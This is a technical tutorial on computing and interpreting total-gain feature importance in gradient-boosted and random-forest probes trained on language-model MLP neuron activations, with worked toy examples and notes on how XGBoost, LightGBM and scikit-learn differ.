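# Ranking features by total split gain in tree ensembles, and what the ranking says about a language model

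## Decision trees trained on a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record. A *probe* is a separate predictor trained on these recordings to predict something about the text or the model's behaviour, such as whether the model will answer a factual question correctly. Many probes are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. A tree probe instead uses a *tree ensemble*, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on single activations.

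Tree ensembles can rank their inputs by *total gain*. Each test in a tree, or *split*, lowers the training error by some amount, and an input's total gain is the sum of these reductions over all the splits on that input. When the inputs are neurons of a language model, a high rank shows that a neuron helped the trees fit their training data. Concluding that the neuron also produces the language model's behaviour requires a further argument and some knowledge of both the trees and the language model.

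### Inside the language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name Pietro Mennea becomes the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). Each token becomes a vector of *d* numbers, which a stack of layers updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the stack in terms of the *residual stream*, in which each token position has one running vector and the blocks in every layer add to it.

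*Attention* blocks carry information between positions. An attention head at the word "of" computes a weight for each position up to its own, and adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions to the stream at "of". The *MLP block*, which Ferrando and colleagues call the feedforward network, works on one position at a time. Leaving out biases and normalisation, its output for a residual vector x is

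MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

Multiplying by W_in turns the *d* numbers into a longer list, commonly four times as long. The function g then acts on each entry separately; a simple choice of g replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying by W_out reduces the list to *d* numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. A *neuron* is one entry of the long list after g. Its column in W_in determines which patterns in x activate it, and its row in W_out determines the vector it contributes, scaled by its activation. The largest GPT-2, one of the two models that Geva and colleagues study, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, so it produces 307,200 neuron activations for every token. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

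The function g is the reason to treat individual neurons as units. Ferrando and colleagues point out that without g, one could rotate the long list and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no coordinate would be more likely than any other to have a meaning. Because g works entry by entry, it breaks this symmetry and makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own.

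A single neuron does not always correspond to a single concept. In *superposition*, a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron is active for several of them. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if concept A activates the first neuron, B the second, and C both. This works as long as A and B rarely occur together, but someone who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell A from C. One response is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are non-zero for any given input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

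An *MLP feature* is any single number read from the MLP block: the activation of a hidden neuron, one coordinate of the block's output, or the activation of one unit in a sparse dictionary trained on the block.

### One row per prompt

In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the subject is the Eiffel Tower, and the *last subject token* is the final piece of that name. An experimenter runs the language model on the prompt, records the MLP features at the last subject token, where the model has access to the whole name, and checks whether the model completes the sentence with "Paris". Doing this for many landmarks gives a table with one row per prompt, one column per MLP feature, and a label for whether the language model answered correctly. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

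*FactCheckmate* (2024), a hallucination detector, labels hidden states as non-factual whenever the model's output differs from the reference answer, then discards examples until the two classes are about equal. Exact matching counts some acceptable paraphrases as errors, so a few labels are wrong. Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly, 1,209 of them for GPT-2. That suits a study of how recall works, but the running case also needs the failures, because a probe of correctness can't be trained on correct answers alone. Even with a single layer's 6,400 neurons and a sample of prompts about the size of theirs, the running case has far more columns (neurons) than rows (prompts).

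Eight rows and three neurons are enough to grow a tree by hand. The figures are invented.

| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | correct |
| Colosseum | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | correct |
| Brandenburg Gate | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | correct |
| Atomium | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | correct |
| Wawel Castle | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | correct |
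| Belém Tower | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | wrong |
| Uspenski Cathedral | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | wrong |
| Kalemegdan Fortress | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | wrong |

### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree starts with all the rows in one group, the root node. The training algorithm tries every possible threshold on every column and keeps the split that makes the labels within the two groups most uniform. On neuron 1, the best threshold is 1.15, halfway between 0.8 and 1.5. The three rows above it are all correct, while the five below it include two correct and three wrong. The best threshold on neuron 2 is 0.8, which separates two correct rows from six that are evenly mixed. No threshold on neuron 3 does better than separating a single correct row from the rest, so the algorithm splits the root on neuron 1.

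The three rows above 1.15 are all labeled "correct", so their group becomes a leaf with that prediction. The algorithm then repeats the whole search within the other five rows, where neuron 2 separates the labels completely. The Atomium and Wawel Castle lie above 0.8, and the three failures lie below it. The tree now has depth two and makes no mistakes on its training table. A new prompt gets the prediction of the leaf it reaches by following the tests.

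This tree never splits on neuron 3, and it splits on neuron 2 only for rows where neuron 1 is low. Both facts result from a greedy search, which takes the best split available at each node and never reconsiders it. Louppe (2014) explains in *Understanding Random Forests* that practical algorithms search this way because finding the smallest tree that best fits the data is an NP-complete problem, with no known efficient solution. He also shows that further splitting never raises the training error, which can fall to zero while the tree memorises noise. Common stopping rules therefore set a maximum depth, a minimum number of rows in a leaf, or a minimum improvement per split.

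Each split compares one column with one threshold, so a tree can only cut the space of activations into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In the superposition example, isolating concept C (both neurons active) takes two splits, one on each neuron, although the language model may represent C as a single concept.

### From one tree to many

Single trees are unstable: change a few rows and the root may split on another column, and everything below changes with it. A *random forest* deals with this by averaging many trees, each grown independently of the others. Every tree gets its own bootstrap sample, which is to say N rows drawn with replacement from the N in the table, so that on average about 37% of the rows are missing from it. At each node, moreover, the algorithm searches only a random subset of the columns. Deliberately handicapping the trees looks perverse until one sees what averaging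 can do for them. If one tree's prediction has variance σ² and the predictions of any two trees have correlation ρ, then Louppe derives for the average of M trees the variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.3, a forest of 500 trees already has a variance of about 0.30σ², and a million more would barely reduce it. Reducing it further requires a lower ρ, which is why the rows and columns are sampled at random.

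*Gradient boosting* grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the version used in the widely used library of the same name. Each leaf holds a numerical score rather than a class, and the prediction for a row is the sum of its scores over all the trees. After each round, a shrinkage factor η scales down the new tree's scores to limit the influence of any single tree.

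The table of landmarks shows the correction at work. Code "correct" as 1 and "wrong" as 0, use squared error for simplicity, and start by predicting the average, 0.625, for every row. The errors are then +0.375 for the correct rows and −0.625 for the wrong ones. Let each tree have one split. The first tree splits on neuron 1 at 1.15, and its two leaves hold the average error of their rows, +0.375 above the threshold and −0.225 below. With η = 0.5 the predictions move to 0.81 and 0.51. What remains is a small error on the three famous landmarks, about +0.49 on the Atomium and Wawel Castle, and −0.51 on the three failures. The best split on these new errors is neuron 2 at 0.8, so that is what the second tree uses. (XGBoost itself works with the first and second derivatives of whatever loss the user picks, which for a correct-or-wrong label is usually the logistic loss.)

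Each tree in a boosted ensemble is fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it, so the split gain a column receives in that tree depends on which columns the earlier trees split on. The order of the trees doesn't matter in a random forest, where each tree is trained independently.

### Tree probes in use

Tree ensembles are an established kind of probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) included XGBoost among five standard methods tested on 113 classification datasets, using activations at the last token of each prompt. How well trees do against linear probes varies with the task. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained single trees to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons. The trees did worse than logistic regression but were easier to interpret: a simplified tree of depth two tested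 for dangerous pathogens, for turning something into an aerosol and for keeping a pathogen viable. These results were preliminary, and a single tree's performance is weak evidence about ensembles. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the company's account of its own product, reports that tree ensembles beat logistic regression at detecting personal information in user messages. A random forest did best on sparse-autoencoder units from Llama 3.1 8B, and XGBoost did best on the raw activations.

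All three groups took their columns from the residual stream. Work on individual MLP neurons has tended to use linear probes, as in *H-Neurons* (2025), which looks for a sparse set of neurons that predicts hallucination, the confident statement of something false. Using neurons as columns seems to lose little accuracy. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a linear probe on selected neurons matched or beat a probe on the residual stream in five of six combinations of model and dataset. The running case combines the two approaches by training trees on neuron activations.

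Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the text, unlike whether a message contains a telephone number, so a language model may not represent correctness anywhere. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on hidden states with predictors that used only features of the prompt. In predicting correctness, the probe scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the strongest of these predictors across all items, but 2.5 points lower on obscure items. Both differences were within the noise between test folds. Larger models may well behave differently. Still, neuron 1 in the table could just be a detector of famous landmarks, and total gain would rank it first even though a list of famous landmarks would serve the trees equally well.

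### Two models and two questions

Total gain is computed from the trees, so it directly shows only which columns they use to predict the label, not which neurons the language model uses to produce its answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) draws a similar distinction for linear probes, between detecting a behaviour from some neurons and localising the behaviour in them.

A feature can have high gain even if the language model doesn't use it, as a ranking from outside the MLP shows. *BEACON* (2026) trained XGBoost to detect hallucinations from 31 features and ranked them by gain importance. The second-ranked feature, with 11.5% of the importance, was an entropy that measures how far 20 sampled answers disagree in meaning. It helps detect hallucinations, but the language model can't use it while answering because it is computed from the finished answers. The top feature,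 with 11.6%, was a related entropy score whose AUROC on its own was only 0.28. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Reversing the score's sign would give an AUROC of 0.72, and a tree can split on it equally well in either direction, so the low figure doesn't support *BEACON*'s conclusion that interactions between features are essential.

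A neuron at the last subject token is active before the language model produces its answer, so timing alone doesn't show whether the neuron helps cause the answer or merely accompanies it. Suppose neuron 1 does respond to fame. The language model is often right about famous places, so the trees split on neuron 1, but setting that neuron to zero could leave the answer "Paris" unchanged because other neurons supply the fact. Conversely, if the language model needs a neuron for every prompt about a city but that neuron has the same activation in every row, the trees cannot split on it and its total gain is zero.

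## How total gain is computed

Each time a gradient-boosting library makes a split, it stores in the tree a score for how much that split lowers the training objective. A feature's total gain is the sum of the scores for all the splits that use it. Computing this sum requires no new data and no further runs of the language model or the trees.

### From a loss function to the gain of one split

Suppose the ensemble already contains some trees and training is about to add another. For prompt i, the label y_i is 1 if the language model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The existing trees give the prompt a score s_i, and the logistic function turns this score into a probability:

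p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−s_i))

Here p_i is the tree ensemble's estimate of the probability that the language model answers prompt i correctly, not a probability that the language model assigns to any token. The logistic loss is −log p_i if the language model answered the prompt correctly and −log(1 − p_i) if it didn't, so the loss is large when the trees assign a high probability to the wrong outcome.

The new tree will add some number f_i to the score. When prompts with different scores share a leaf, no simple formula gives the number that minimises their combined loss. Chen and Guestrin therefore replace the loss with a second-order Taylor expansion, a parabola that has the same height, slope and curvature as the loss at the current score:

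loss(s_i + f_i) ≈ loss(s_i) + g_i f_i + ½ h_i f_i²

The slope g_i is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the score, and the curvature h_i is the second. (This g has nothing to do with the activation function in the language model's MLP block.) *Customer Churn Prediction on Structured Data Using FT-Transformer and Stacking Ensembles* (2026), which applies XGBoost to another yes-or-no label, gives both derivatives for the logistic loss:

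g_i = p_i − y_i

h_i = p_i(1 − p_i)

If p_i is 0.5 and the language model answered correctly, then g_i is −0.5 and h_i is 0.25. The slope g_i is negative, so raising the score would lower the loss. As p_i approaches 0 or 1, the curvature h_i approaches zero. If the trees' prediction is also correct, the slope approaches zero too, and the prompt contributes little to the gains of later trees.

All the prompts in a leaf receive the same number w. Let G be the sum of their slopes and H the sum of their curvatures. Without the constant term, the leaf contributes

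G w + ½(H + λ)w² + γ

to the objective. The parameter λ penalises large leaf values, and γ is a fixed charge for each leaf. The expression is a parabola in w whose derivative, G + (H + λ)w, is zero at

w = −G/(H + λ)

Substituting this value back gives −½G²/(H + λ) + γ. G is large when the ensemble is wrong in the same direction on every prompt in a leaf, so that a single correction helps them all, and near zero when the errors cancel and no single correction helps much.

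A split replaces one leaf with two. Its gain is the objective before the split minus the objective after it:

gain = ½[G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

The subscripts L and R mark the left and right groups. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains the four terms as the score of the new left leaf, the score of the new right leaf, the score of the original leaf, and a penalty for adding a leaf. Because G = G_L + G_R, the gain is largest when a split separates errors that cancelled each other in the parent.

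To find the best split, the algorithm sorts the prompts by each neuron's activation and moves through them in order, adding each prompt's g and h to the left-hand sums and finding the right-hand sums by subtraction. With 6,400 neurons and 1,200 prompts, the root has up to 7.7 million candidate splits, but each takes only a few arithmetic operations, so the search is fast. For larger tables, Chen and Guestrin describe an approximate version that tries only thresholds at percentiles of each column, so the stored gain is the highest among those thresholds.

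### Adding the gains of two neurons

The *total gain* of feature j is a double sum:

total gain(j) = Σ over trees Σ over splits on j of gain(split)

*Average gain* is the total gain for j divided by the number of splits on j. The two measures can rank the same neurons differently, as in the small tree below. In this example, A and B are neurons in the language model, each recorded only as on (1) or off (0) at the last subject token.

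| Prompts | A | B | Language model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | correct |

In this example, λ is 1, γ is 0, leaves can be any size, and every prompt starts at a probability of 0.5. Each correct answer then has g = −0.5, each wrong one has g = +0.5, and every prompt has h = 0.25. The root holds four correct and four wrong answers, so G = 0 and H = 2.

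Splitting the root on A puts three correct answers and one wrong one on the A = 1 side, where G = −1 and H = 1. The other side is the mirror image, with G = +1 and H = 1. The gain is

½[1/(1 + 1) + 1/(1 + 1) − 0] = 0.5

Splitting the root on B gains nothing. The language model is right three times and wrong three times when B is on, and right once and wrong once when B is off, so G = 0 in both groups. B alone carries no information about the answers, so the algorithm splits on A.

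Within the A = 1 group, B separates the three correct answers (G = −1.5, H = 0.75) from the wrong one (G = 0.5, H = 0.25). The gain is

½[2.25/1.75 + 0.25/1.25 − 1/2] = 0.493

The split on B in the A = 0 group has the same gain, with the signs of G reversed. B's two splits therefore have a total gain of 0.986, against 0.5 for A. B ranks first by total gain but second by average gain, with 0.493 to A's 0.5.

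The arithmetic behind B's high total is correct. The best prediction depends on whether A and B agree, and the trees can use B only after a split on A. The formula then credits B with the whole improvement below the root, although the split on A made it possible. A reader could not tell from either ranking that the two neurons work as a pair.

A's lead on average gain also depends on λ and the number of trees. With λ = 0, A's split gains 1 and each of B's gains 1.5, so B leads on both measures. B also leads if we keep the original settings and add a second tree with a learning rate (the shrinkage factor η) of 0.3. The second tree again splits on A and then on B, but A gains 0.354 and each B split gains 0.404. Over the two trees, A averages 0.427 and B averages 0.448.

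More generally, total gain is preferable because it counts every useful split in a neuron's favor. Suppose that one neuron has a single split with a gain of 10, while another has an equally good split and 20 further splits that gain 0.5 each. The second neuron has contributed more to the trees, and its total is 20, but its average is only 0.95 because the modest splits pull it down. An advantage of average gain is that a long run of tiny splits can't push a feature up the ranking. Such splits can increase the total even for a null feature, one that is unrelated to the label.

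### The random-forest version

In a random forest, each tree measures its splits against the original labels. The usual measure for a yes-or-no label is *Gini impurity*, which for a node with a share q of correct answers is

i = 2q(1 − q)

This is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a node with only one kind of answer. A split's decrease in impurity is the parent's impurity minus the average impurity of its children, weighted by their numbers of prompts:

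Δi = i − (N_L/N_t) i_L − (N_R/N_t) i_R

where N_t is the number of prompts in the node. The *mean decrease in impurity* (MDI) of feature j weights each decrease by the share of all N prompts that reach the node, then averages over the M trees:

MDI(j) = (1/M) Σ over trees Σ over splits on j of (N_t/N) Δi

This example uses the same eight prompts and the same tree, without resampling. The root has an impurity of 0.5 and both of its children have 0.375, so A's split contributes 0.125. Each B split removes the remaining 0.375, but only half the prompts reach it, so it contributes 0.1875. MDI is 0.125 for A and, across its two splits, 0.375 for B. These values add up to 0.5, the impurity of the root, because the leaves are pure.

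Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, treat gain importance and MDI as the same measure. They leave out λ and γ and divide the boosting gain by the number of training examples. With that definition, the gains in the first boosted tree of the A/B example equal the Gini values, 0.125 for A and 0.1875 for each B split, because every prompt starts with the same curvature. In later boosted trees, the curvatures and remaining errors vary from prompt to prompt, so the boosting and Gini rankings can differ even when the language model and the recorded activations are the same.

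### Counts, cover and gain in the libraries

Besides gain, XGBoost can report a feature's *split count*, which is the number of splits that use it, and its *cover*. Cover measures roughly how many prompts reach a split, with each prompt weighted by its curvature h. In the A/B tree, the root has a cover of 2 and each B split has a cover of 1.

| Measure | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | B |
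| Average cover | 2 | 1 | A |
| Total cover | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Average gain | 0.5 | 0.493 | A |
| Total gain | 0.5 | 0.986 | B |
| MDI, same tree | 0.125 | 0.375 | B |

Split count counts a split that fixes hundreds of predictions the same as one that fixes two. In every tree, the root split has the highest cover, however little it improves the predictions. Only the gain measures reflect how much a split lowers the objective.

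XGBoost's Python and R packages use the word "gain" differently. According to the *Python API Reference*, get_score returns split counts ("weight") by default, the average gain of a feature's splits with the option "gain", and the sum with "total_gain". In R, XGBoost's *Feature importance* defines the Gain column as a feature's fractional contribution to the model, based on the total gain of its splits. For the A/B tree, the "gain" option in Python would rank A first, while the Gain column in R would rank B first, with 66% of the gain.

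XGBoost's Python package also has classes that imitate scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. Their attribute feature_importances_ gives the average gain by default, rescaled so that the values add up to 1. eli5, a separate package for explaining models, also uses XGBoost's "gain" by default and reports values that sum to 1. These values are shares of the summed averages, not of the total gain. In the A/B tree, they would be 50.4% for A and 49.6% for B, while the shares of total gain are 34% and 66%. The percentages in *BEACON*'s ranking of hallucination features could be either kind of share, since the label "gain importance" fits both calculations.

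LightGBM, another widely used boosting library, has a Python interface that by default measures a feature's importance by the number of splits that use it. Its "gain" option returns the unscaled total gain. The random forests in scikit-learn normalise MDI within each tree, average it over the trees and rescale the results to sum to 1.

| Interface | Default result | Meaning of "gain" |
|---|---|---|
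| XGBoost in Python, get_score | split count | average gain |
| XGBoost in Python, feature_importances_ | average gain, rescaled to sum to 1 | average gain |
| XGBoost in R, xgb.importance | table of gain, cover and frequency | share of total gain |
| LightGBM in Python | split count | total gain |
| scikit-learn random forest | MDI, rescaled to sum to 1 | the term is not used |

A published ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless both the library and the importance option are given. In XGBoost's Python interface, explicitly requesting "total_gain" is the safe way to get a total-gain ranking.

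### What the stored gain leaves out

XGBoost's stored gains appear to omit both the factor ½ and the penalty γ. Chen and Guestrin's exact search algorithm also scores splits without them. dataShrimp, in *how is xgboost quality calculated*, found the same omissions in the library's source code while trying to reproduce the gain of a root split. The calculation matched the library's value of 4,000.53 only after dataShrimp left out ½ and γ and set λ to 1. The answer is undated and may describe an old release. For example, it cites a documented default of 0 for λ, but XGBoost's documentation now gives 1.

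Leaving out ½ doubles every gain and cannot change a ranking. In the A/B tree, XGBoost's stored totals would be 1 for A and 1.971 for B instead of 0.5 and 0.986. Leaving out γ can change a ranking, because the formula subtracts γ once per split and so lowers the totals of features with many splits more. If γ were 0.49, subtracting it would leave A with a total of 0.01 and B with 0.006, so A would rank first. B ranks first in the stored totals because they leave out γ.

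In the library, γ acts instead as a threshold for pruning. After building a tree, XGBoost removes splits whose gain is too low, according to *Benchmarking state-of-the-art gradient boosting algorithms for classification* (2023). λ lowers the gains, so it also affects how many splits XGBoost removes. While the tree is still growing, the algorithm applies a much lower threshold to each split it evaluates, fixed at one millionth, according to *Meaning of kRtEps*, a thread on XGBoost's user forum. γ defaults to 0 in XGBoost's documentation, so by default the library keeps a split for almost any improvement on the training data, provided the split meets the limits on depth and leaf size.

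Pruning can change a total-gain ranking abruptly. By the formula, a γ of 0.495 would delete both B splits, which gain 0.493 each, and keep A's split, which gains 0.5. B would drop from first place to a total of zero. If XGBoost compares γ with its doubled gains, the equivalent setting would be 0.99.

### Shares and groups

Raw totals depend on the size of the training table because G and H are sums over prompts. Copying each of the eight rows once adds no evidence about A, but it raises the gain of A's split from 0.5 to 1.33. The gain more than doubles because a fixed λ matters less when there are more rows. People therefore usually divide each feature's total by the sum of the totals for all features. This *normalisation* preserves the order and gives shares that add up to 1.

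A feature's share is its fraction of the total gain, so it doesn't show how large that total is. Even if the trees fail to predict the language model's mistakes on new prompts, the shares add up to 1, and one neuron may have 20% of the gain. A normalised ranking should therefore be reported with the ensemble's accuracy on held-out prompts. The shares also depend on which columns the experimenter included, because removing a neuron changes the total gain and allows the trees to split on other neurons instead.

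Total gains can also be summed over groups of features, because each split uses only one feature and so belongs to only one group. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, summed gains this way to find out which early measurements predict how well a language model will do after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter language model and used LightGBM to predict which of each pair would score higher after fine-tuning. Its features were measurements of the whole language model, not activations inside it.

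Zeng and colleagues had five scores for each variant. Two were forms of *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, and three were results on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. For each pair of variants, they made four columns from each score: the two variants' values, the difference between them, and their product. LightGBM calculated each column's total gain by summing the reduction in logistic loss over all the splits on that column. The researchers then added up the gains of each score's four columns and divided the result by the sum over all five scores.

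Grouping made sense here because the four columns contain overlapping information. A tree can learn which variant has the lower perplexity from the difference or, with more splits, from the two separate values. If the question is whether perplexity matters, how the gain is divided among those columns is not very important. Each group also had the same number of columns, so none had an advantage from its size.

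A few-shot score on tasks that combine retrieval with answering had the most gain for all three kinds of fine-tuning task. More surprisingly, ordinary perplexity had more gain for commonsense reasoning than a few-shot commonsense score did, although choosing the variant with the better perplexity identified the better fine-tuned variant in only 33% of pairs, compared with 57% for the few-shot score. Total gain doesn't record the direction of a relationship, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that the trees used perplexity's negative correlation with later performance. The figures fit this explanation. As with *BEACON*'s entropy score, the reversed rule is better than guessing, and it is right in about 67% of pairs.

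An experimenter with columns from all 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 could sum total gain within each layer in the same way. Each layer has 6,400 neurons, so the comparison would be fairer than one between groups of 50 and 5,000 neurons, where the larger group has more chances to produce a split that fits the training labels by luck. Average gains cannot be added this way. The average gain for A and B together is their total gain of 1.486 divided by their three splits, or 0.495.

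### How training settings change the totals

The algorithm applies the *learning rate* η only after it has chosen a tree's splits, so the stored gains are for a full step, which the ensemble takes only when η is 1. The first tree in the A/B example has gains of 0.5 and 0.986 at any learning rate, but the amount it reduces the loss depends on the rate. The average loss per prompt falls from 0.693 to 0.394 at a rate of 1, but only to 0.657 at a rate of 0.1.

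The size of the discrepancy follows from the parabola. Replacing the best leaf value w with ηw achieves only a fraction 2η − η² of the stored gain. This is 51% at a learning rate of 0.3, which is XGBoost's default, and 19% at 0.1. A lower rate leaves more error for later trees to correct, and the algorithm stores another gain each time they do. If a user lowers the rate from 0.3 to 0.1 and adds enough trees to reach the same fit, the totals grow by a factor of roughly 0.51/0.19, or 2.7, although the ensemble fits the data no better. Normalisation removes this inflation, but the shares may still differ because the ensembles may choose different splits.

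Adding trees raises a feature's total gain if the new trees use that feature, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The first trees usually have the largest gains because they correct the largest errors, and later trees may mostly fit noise in the training labels. XGBoost's R function accepts a list of trees, so a user can compute the ranking from the first 50 and again from all of them. If a neuron's rank depends mainly on late trees, the user can check whether those trees improved accuracy on held-out prompts. When the label has more than two classes, XGBoost grows a separate tree for each class in every round and by default adds their gains together. The user can rank features for a single class by listing only that class's trees.

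Tree depth determines whether some features can have any gain. In the A/B example, B is useful only below a split on A, so with one split per tree it would have no gain, however many trees the algorithm grew. At depth two, B has a higher total gain than A. XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, which gives features many chances to receive gain that depends on earlier splits.

A limit on leaf size can have the same effect as a limit on depth. XGBoost's min_child_weight sets the smallest curvature sum H that a leaf may have, and its default is 1. Both B splits in the example create leaves with H of 0.75 and 0.25, so XGBoost would reject them by default and B's total would be zero. A leaf needs four prompts to reach this minimum when their predicted probabilities are 0.5, but 22 when they are 0.95, because confident predictions have less curvature. As training goes on, a leaf of well-predicted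 prompts therefore needs more prompts to reach the same minimum.

Increasing λ lowers every gain in a given tree, but it lowers the gains from splitting small groups most. When λ rises from 0 to 10, the gain of A's split in the example falls from 1 to 0.091, a factor of 11. The gain of each B split falls from 1.5 to 0.071, a factor of 21, because its leaves hold fewer prompts. A stronger penalty therefore shifts the shares towards features that the trees use near the root. The penalty also makes the total gain differ from the fall in the loss. With λ at 1 and a full step, the total loss over the eight prompts falls by 2.40, while the three gains add up to only 1.486. Most of the difference is the penalty on the leaf values, which is part of the objective but not the loss.

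XGBoost can also consider only a random subset of the columns for each tree, each level of a tree and each split. The fractions multiply, so keeping half the columns at all three stages leaves only 800 of 6,400 neurons as candidates for any one split. A neuron can receive gain only from splits where it is a candidate, so a weaker neuron can be used for a split when a stronger one has been left out.

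Even without hidden columns, many neurons will have zero total gain. Zeng and colleagues used LightGBM's default settings of 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. A tree with 31 leaves has 30 splits, so the ensemble has at most 3,000 splits. If it were trained on the 6,400 neurons of one GPT-2 layer, at least 3,400 of them would tie at zero. XGBoost's get_score omits such features from its output, so anyone comparing rankings from two ensembles has to add the missing neurons back as zeros.

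## Why MLP features at the last subject token are ranked this way

Total gain can rank the columns of any table. Using it to rank the neurons at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" also means choosing a position in the prompt, a component of the language model, a type of predictor and a score. Experiments on how language models recall facts motivate the choice of position and component. The predictor and score are chosen because of how trees handle thousands of columns and few rows.

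### The position: the end of the name

Attention brings in information only from earlier positions, so the activations at "Tower" are the same in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". A tree probe trained on these activations can learn only how the language model processes the name, before the prompt specifies which fact to complete.

That would be an odd place to look if language models retrieved facts only at the end of a prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence that retrieval starts earlier. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a language model into another. They ran the largest GPT-2 three times on each prompt. The clean run recorded every activation. The corrupted run added random noise to the vectors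 of the subject tokens, which made the correct answer less likely. The last run kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its clean value. The score for that vector is

indirect effect = P(correct answer, noise with one vector restored) − P(correct answer, noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss, even though the other subject tokens stayed corrupted. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the language model computes its prediction from there.

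Geva and colleagues blocked information instead of restoring it, by stopping the final position from attending to the subject tokens in windows of nine GPT-2 layers. This lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

To see what the vector at the last subject token contains, they also multiplied it by the matrix that normally produces next-token scores and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, a much larger share than at other positions. Of the subject tokens, only the last has access to the whole name. At "Piet", the text so far doesn't distinguish Pietro Mennea from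 any other Pietro.

From these results, Geva and colleagues built a three-step account of recall:

1. MLP blocks in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. The words that express the relation, such as "is located in the city of", pass information to the final position.
3. Attention heads at the final position use the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's vector.

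In 68.2% of queries, at least one attention layer's update to the final position had the predicted answer as its top token. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so extraction raised its rank substantially. This limits what a probe at the last subject token can achieve. The neurons there may show an error if the language model gives the wrong city because it never added the right attributes to the vector for "Kalemegdan Fortress", but if the attributes were present and the attention heads extracted the wrong one, the error happened later and at another position.

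Moving the probe to the end of the prompt would give it access to these later steps, but the MLP features there are less specific to the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that MLP layers at the final token often boost many possible answers to a relation at once, without favouring the correct one. This pattern was consistent across subjects, though the paper measured only the layers' direct effect on the output. For the landmark prompts, such neurons would respond to the question asking for a city, which is the same in every row, so the trees could not use it to split the data.

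The last subject token is a worse choice when a question has several answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) used causal tracing on such questions and found that both the subject and the answers already given matter, because the language model must avoid repeating answers. The landmark prompts don't have this problem because each has one answer.

### The component: MLP blocks

Causal tracing can also restore the output of just one type of block. At the last subject token, Meng and colleagues recovered up to 6.6 percentage points by restoring MLP outputs and 1.6 by restoring attention outputs. They then restored a vector in a low layer while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so the restored information had been acting through the MLP blocks above. Freezing attention did not remove the effect.

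Geva and colleagues got a similar result by ablation. Setting early MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero over ten consecutive layers reduced the share of subject-related tokens by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention outputs.

As a further test, Meng and colleagues changed facts by editing the W_out matrix of a single MLP block. To identify a subject, they used the activations of the block's hidden neurons, after the function g, at the last subject token, which are the same numbers that fill the columns in the running case. Their method produced the new answer for 99.8% of edited statements, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. On its own, the success rate is weak evidence about location, because ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%. Geva and colleagues also cite work in which Hase and colleagues changed facts by editing weights away from the sites that tracing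 had identified.

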